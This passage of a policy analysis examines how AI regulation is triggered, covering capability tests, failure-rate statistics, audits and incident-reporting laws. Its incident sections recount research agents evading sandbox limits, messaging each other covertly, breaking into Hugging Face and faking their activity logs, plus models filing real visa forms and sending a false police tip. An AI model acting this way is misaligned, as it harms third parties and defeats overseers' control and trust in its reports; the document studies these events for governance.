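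In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support" the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended, and an attempt at misuse doesn't show that the model would have helped much. But the report makes it harder to argue that nobody would try to misuse the models this way.

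### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether a model helps novices by having them do laboratory work with or without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help when their answers were not filtered.

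The participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

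The other measurements mostly favoured the models.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with AI models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

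This is some evidence that the 2025 precaution was a false positive. The trial included Claude Opus 4, and the participants had roughly the background that the lower threshold describes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. High scores on written biology tests evidently overstated how much the models would help a beginner in the lab.

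But the trial had only nine successes in total, so the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that would matter a great deal to a regulator.

The result is also weak evidence about later models. Since the trial, developers have released much more capable ones, and people have become more practised at using them. In the trial, 40 percent of participants with access to the models never gave them an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have been the most useful input. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst case. The trial did not address the higher threshold, CB-2, because that threshold concerns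 well-funded teams with recent PhDs. Such people can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may gain more from the same model than a novice does.

Trials like this are too slow to be the trigger. This one ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February, after the participating companies had moved on to newer models. Regulators could still use such trials to check whether quicker tests predict what people achieve in practice, and adjust the thresholds accordingly.

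### Abilities that the tests miss

A test can also make a model look safer than it is, most simply because the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic (2026) admitted in a 2024 review of its first year under the policy that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company considered it unlikely that it was substantially underestimating its models.

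The number of attempts a tester allows can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem in 5 percent of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, and in fifty it is about 92 percent. How dangerous this ability is depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy with software that either runs or doesn't, and much harder with laboratory instructions.

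Tests also become saturated once models score close to the maximum, and then no longer distinguish a model just above the tested level from one far above it. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low rested partly on judgement. Anthropic had similarly acknowledged in February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that a model had reached the company's threshold for AI that can carry out AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

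A saturated test can lead to false negatives if the developer replaces it with an opinion that favours release. A cautious developer can instead assume that the model has the ability, as precautionary classification requires.

The faster models improve, the sooner testers need harder tests. Suppose the best models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 30 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. After a year it would be eight times as long, and testers would need tasks that take a person 240 hours. To time one such task, they would have to pay a skilled person for six working weeks, and they would need several people per task to get a reliable average. Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between its general risk reports, and in that time the task length would almost triple. A finding that one model is comfortably below a threshold might therefore not hold for its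 successor a few months later.

Test findings would become outdated even sooner if models improved suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Evidence from outside the planned tests can also change an assessment. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

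### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly honest test with no failures leaves room for a good many later. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does what they fear. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound on a model's failure rate p is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 5 percent. For small p, this bound is approximately 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure leave an upper bound of about 1 percent. If users then run the model a million times a day, the test result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day.

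| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the developer cannot infer from 300 clean runs that the behaviour will be rare in absolute terms. The first row might be acceptable for a filter that occasionally lets a rude answer through, but even the last row may not be acceptable for one that should stop help with a weapon.

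The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to wording or format that preserved meaning switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Attackers look for the wording that works. If a filter fails independently in 1 percent of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Detecting repeated attempts can therefore achieve more than slightly improving the filter.

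Levy and Perl want the law to state in numbers how much failure is acceptable. They point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the other major frameworks they examine do this. In their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers then compute an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate from samples, without access to its inner workings. This separates the political decision about how much failure to accept from the technical one about whether a system meets that limit, so a company could no longer make both.

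The method suits the automatic braking system used to demonstrate it better than it suits a general-purpose model. Somebody can describe the road scenes a car will meet, but a chatbot's inputs are whatever people type. To define the range of those inputs, the authority would need to know how people will use the model, and a use-agnostic trigger is supposed to work without that information. The method also estimates ordinary errors under small random disturbances and explicitly leaves out deliberate attacks. It could help to certify a particular product built on a model, but would do little to identify which models are dangerous.

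### Developers who set their own thresholds

In most current frameworks the developer picks the harms, describes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The developer also loses revenue if the assessment is unfavourable, and it can influence the assessment by choosing an easier test, interpreting an ambiguous result generously or redefining the threshold.

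The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth that year. Most legislatures could not revise a law that often. The policy's unusually candid change log lets readers trace what happened to particular commitments.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A reasoned case replaced fixed tests, and the interval between full assessments grew from three months to six | Fixed methods went out of date, and the short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
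| March 2025 | The company dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance, and added new thresholds | Abilities do not fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger lay elsewhere |
| February 2026 | The company stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of competitors | A developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe |
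| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research became harder to meet | It should capture only the start of dramatic self-improvement |

The February 2026 change went furthest. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. For instance, it would do so if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or that every competitor close to having one has strong safety measures, though either is hard to establish about rival companies.

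Anthropic argues, plausibly, that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful may end up in the lead. But every developer can make the same argument, and it makes each company's threshold depend on its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rule binding all developers would remove this excuse. Anthropic itself concludes in its policy that third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments.

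The revisions to the threshold for automated AI research show how hard it can be to tell gaming from honest correction. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, with two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, with a factor of three from more compute and a factor of three from better algorithms. Doubling that rate would multiply effective compute by 81 in a year.

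Since July, a slowdown from other causes can cancel out AI's contribution. If progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its usual rate, and the tools brought it back to normal, they would have doubled the pace of research, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That reason is coherent, but it means the company could rely heavily on AI to do its research for some time without setting off the trigger.

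If the aim was to stay below the threshold, the change did not work for long. On November 9 the system card for Mythos 5.2 said, while acknowledging uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A trigger that uses a forecast gives earlier warning than a test of a finished model. But some of the policy's duties apply only to a model that has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear how much the announcement obliges Anthropic to do now.

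Meeting a threshold also does not guarantee that the safeguards are on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The trigger had worked, since the company had classified its models as needing the filters. More testing of the models would not have revealed that some of the traffic bypassed the filters.

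On November 30 Anthropic went beyond what its thresholds required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic started the pause on its own judgement and can end it the same way.

### Outside testers and auditors

Some developers already let outsiders test their models before release, on terms the developer largely sets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said it had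 not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Such a test is a useful check on the company's own results, and in this case the two agreed. But it does not change who makes the decision about the threshold. Ten days is also a short time to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, especially on tasks that would take a person days.

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these individual arrangements with audits, in which independent experts verify a company's claims using confidential information. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's. They would see training records, internal decisions and the models, and interview staff. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and people who moved between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new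 job.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they use more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because nobody can yet carry out the two highest.

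An audit of the whole company could have found the contractors' unfiltered traffic, which a test of the model could not. Such an audit would also make it harder to choose an easy test or soften an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. Auditors would then have reason to look again between scheduled reports, when an old test result may no longer describe the newest model.

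An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company, so Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors and for a public-interest body that could withdraw their accreditation. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits, though this conflict of interest is smaller than the one they want to correct.

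Anthropic has adopted part of this voluntarily. Its policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, receive a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, must approve the reviewer and can request a review at other times. A separate yearly third-party review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

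Auditors would still have to work with the same imperfect tests. An independent expert can establish that a company ran a poor test, but if no good test exists for an ability, the expert can only report that it is unknown whether the model has it. Today the developer usually decides whether to release the model anyway. Under an audit law, that decision could fall to a regulator with no financial stake in it.

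## Incident reporting in operation

Unlike a capability test, an incident trigger does not require anyone to guess the dangers in advance, but the law still has to define which events count. In the summer of 2026, California's definition proved too narrow to cover a case that alarmed much of the industry. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

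### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where both developers and members of the public can file reports. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

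Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymized yearly summary. These provisions don't require anyone to investigate an incident or fix its cause. A developer that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

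The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Its definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

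| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from model theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Providers of models with systemic risk |
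| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What follows | The Office reviews the report and may pass it on | The AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model and request mitigation |

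New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York's deadline is shorter, but it applies only to events that meet the definition. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The state also set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

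### The Hugging Face case

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents running on these models got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other. The agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, including the forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it were not aware of the messages or what they meant. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

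The test behind the incident measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack another company, but by July 11 they were running commands on its servers, and they later obtained some private data and login credentials. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of them ran on one of the unreleased research models, and some on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

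Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16 attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. OpenAI connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and on July 21 it notified Hugging Face and published its first account.

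OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour, but only between June 26 and July 13. Mission Local reports that the two organisations agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the incident and fixed the problems. The resulting outside report therefore can't explain why the warning signs in May did not lead to action, which is one of the most important questions for a regulator.

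### Why California's threshold was not met

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In Mission Local's account, he gave no more specific reason, and a spokesperson later said only that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the law's compute threshold, while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited the amount of harm the law requires and an exclusion for safety evaluations. OpenAI later asked to extend the law to models in training, which suggests that the stage of development was the problem.

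The text of the law gives little support to the last of these explanations. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a frontier model, whether or not the developer has released it, and the report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. The law also does not exclude safety evaluations in general. Its only such exclusion is for deception by a model during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception.

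The compute threshold may have played a part. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below 10^26 operations. OpenAI has described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't establish whether either model is above the threshold. McCandlish works for a competitor and would not normally know whether they are.

The definition of harm is the clearest obstacle because it rules out three of the law's four kinds of incident, regardless of the models' size or stage of development.

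| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
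| A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The deception category is harder to rule out. When Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, they thought the test had not been designed to elicit an attack on a real company, but could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

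The case for reporting grew stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Snow testified 16 days before these reports came out, so his conclusion could not account for them. A good lawyer could now argue that the incident met every element of the deception category, though "materially increased catastrophic risk" is vague enough for OpenAI's lawyers to argue the opposite.

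A developer has to make this judgement itself before it files a report. Arnold and Llerena observe that finding out whether a model was deceptive or showed a greater risk may require an investigation, which is what a report is meant to start. The arrangement also favours a developer that prefers not to find out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

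### Proposals for a wider definition

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face case. It also covers some near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of causing a breach, but it would leave out harmful actions that don't require a break-in.

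Anthropic disclosed two such actions in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither episode seems to have exposed confidential information, so OpenAI's definition probably would not cover them.

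Federal agencies have written a definition that would fit better. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for what the Trump administration calls a "super intelligence control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

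This definition compares what an agent did with what its operator allowed, so it does not require a list of possible harms. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident. The definition is less useful for misuse, because it excludes events caused mainly by an attacker who directs the agent. It also seems to exclude an agent that follows harmful instructions from its own user, so a reporting system would need a separate category for such cases.

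The White House's new task force on advanced AI said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. How much this adds to existing laws will depend on whether companies face a penalty for failing to disclose incidents.

Arnold and Llerena suggest asking whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. They would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity, and security failures. They argue that a broad definition is acceptable as long as the report is short, and that legislators can use a narrower one for more burdensome duties. During an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice and provide the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies could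 combine and anonymise.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, also recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks on whether developers have made the repairs they promised. These proposals address a weakness that a wider definition would not fix, which is how little detail a report must contain. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion to California, it could have met the requirement with a few sentences.

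In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

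These are recommendations, and SB 53's definition stands until the legislature amends it. Legislators who adopt them will need to keep the reporting threshold well below the shutdown threshold, because a mistaken shutdown does far more harm than an unnecessary report.

Officials also have to triage the reports they receive, sorting them by urgency and importance so that they deal with the most serious ones first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also urges California to ensure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. The two aims conflict to some extent, because each extension of the reporting duty gives officials more to sort.

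### The AI Act's research exemption

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. The EU's definition of a reportable incident appears to fit the case better than California's, because serious harm to property can qualify and the code of practice mentions cyberattacks. But Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the companies' internal tests.

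The exemption fits the research model quite well, since OpenAI never meant to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well if that model was already on the European market at the time of the test. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in does not easily fit that definition.

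The Commission apparently thinks it has a case. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the EU's requirement to report serious incidents might not cover accidents with developers' newest models, which developers usually test internally before anyone else can use them.

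### What companies disclose on their own

Without a reporting duty that covers such events, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, so the public learned of many of them weeks or months later. In one case from June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

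SB 53 would not have helped Australia, because it does not generally require developers to warn the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. They must report to California, or to another appropriate authority when lives are in imminent danger. A breach of a health data portal would also fail to meet most parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident unless somebody was injured.

A company can be late in noticing an incident or late in reporting it. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so if the law had covered the tip, Anthropic could have met the deadline even though the police were not told for more than two months. Starting the deadline at discovery is fair to a company that could not have found the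 incident sooner, but it gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report than one with good monitoring.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted other companies to examine their own tests. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and Meta disclosed similar cases. This is probably the best argument for publishing incident reports instead of keeping them confidential. It also shows that a legal duty to report would have had limited use before then, because the companies could not report incidents they had not noticed.

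Disclosure can expose a company to legal action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served it with a subpoena by October 2, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The state was able to act without its incident trigger, but only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the event public. Other companies may now be more reluctant to publish. Hoefer notes that a candid report about what engineers knew, and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

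### Under-reporting and noise in older systems

The United States has collected reports of problems with medical devices for decades. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear about it. Hospitals had no legal duty to report problems until Congress imposed one in 1990.

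Today the FDA also has the opposite problem, because it receives more than two million device reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for about 185 people. Many are incomplete, and a report does not establish that the device caused the harm. A state office with a few specialists would need a good method of triage to handle even a small fraction of that number.

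Aviation has dealt with people's reluctance to report safety problems by protecting those who do. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report them in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

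Accidents and crimes get no such protection, so the model is not a general amnesty. GovAI's proposal for AI similarly recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. The comparison is limited because a pilot who reports a mistake risks a personal penalty and usually has little to gain by hiding a fault in the aircraft, while an AI company may be reporting a defect in its main product. Protection from fines might not outweigh the loss of customers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also calls for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

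Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news coverage, so they don't depend on reluctant companies to report. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56 percent more than the year before. The FDA receives that many device reports in about an hour. It seems much more likely that most AI problems never make the news than that AI causes very few.

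The OECD's incident monitor, which also draws on the news, had an entry on the Hugging Face breach by July 20, a day before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary and classifies the event as direct harm to property. The monitor was faster than any reporting law, but it could include only what Hugging Face had made public. It would have had no entry if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion or had chosen not to disclose it.

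### Why counts do not give rates

Regulators would like to know how often incidents happen and whether they are becoming more common. The number of reports cannot answer this, because it depends on four things:

reports = n × p × d × r

Here n is the number of times a system runs, p is the chance of an incident in each run, d is the share of incidents that somebody notices, and r is the share of noticed incidents that somebody reports. Only p measures how safe the system is. An example with two invented developers shows how misleading the total can be.

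| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those reported | 100% | 50% |
| Reports | 80 | 5 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 1 | 10 |

Developer A has filed 16 times as many reports, although its agents are ten times safer per run. A regulator who went by the totals would investigate the wrong company and teach both to look less carefully. Totals can also mislead about changes over time. If the share of device problems reported had risen from 0.5 to 1 percent, the FDA would have received twice as many reports without any device becoming more dangerous. The agency warns against using its reports to calculate or compare rates.

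The 19 cases OpenAI published therefore cannot show that its agents are more dangerous than those of a company that has published none. To estimate an incident rate, a regulator would also need to know how many agents the company ran, for how long and with what access, and how thoroughly it had searched the records. An independent reviewer could estimate d by planting known incidents in the logs and counting how many the company's monitoring finds.

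Counting incidents also requires deciding what counts as one incident. At OpenAI, 700 agents took part in one attack, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. A database might list this as one incident, while a company that logged each agent separately would have hundreds. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could likewise be counted as one incident or as 20. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency will remain unreliable until there are standards for what an incident report contains and how companies analyse an incident afterwards.

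An incident trigger can work without reliable incident rates, because one serious enough report justifies an investigation. Totals matter more when officials decide whether a safeguard has worked or which company to inspect next.

### Near misses and models nobody monitors

An incident trigger can give early warning of a catastrophe only if it covers near misses. California's definition of an incident leaves out most of them, because it requires death, injury or enormous damage in every case except one kind of deception.

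A near miss might provide weeks of warning, as OpenAI's experience shows. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. If a law had required the company to report this within 15 days, the state would have heard by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A report might not have prevented the attack, because the team's observation did not reach the people at OpenAI who needed it, and a state official might not have understood its importance any better. But a legal duty to report would at least have given someone at the company a reason to ask what the observation meant.

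A broad near-miss rule would also produce many unimportant reports. OpenAI says most cases of cheating by its models are simple shortcuts, such as looking up answers on public websites. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tries to get around a restriction. The developer would have 1,000 attempts to report each month, nearly all of them harmless. Arnold and Llerena's periodic, combined reports would suit these attempts, and the rule could require immediate notice only when an agent leaves its test environment or reaches somebody else's system.

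Even a well-designed reporting duty depends on someone being able to observe the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs for the copies people run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might learn of it from news reports.

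Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model. That would bring in organisations that see the harm but may not know which model caused it. Hugging Face, for example, did not know when it disclosed the attack. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to the company responsible for the agent. Until those exist, a regulator can start an investigation from a victim's report but may not know which developer to investigate.

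## User numbers, revenue and reach

A regulator who uses scale as a trigger needs only a company's user numbers, revenue or spending, and doesn't have to wait for harm or guess which dangerous abilities to test for. The regulator also already knows the company and its product, whereas after an incident it may not know whose model was responsible. But a regulator cannot tell from these figures what a model can do, and a very dangerous model may have few users and earn nothing.

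### Small defects, many users

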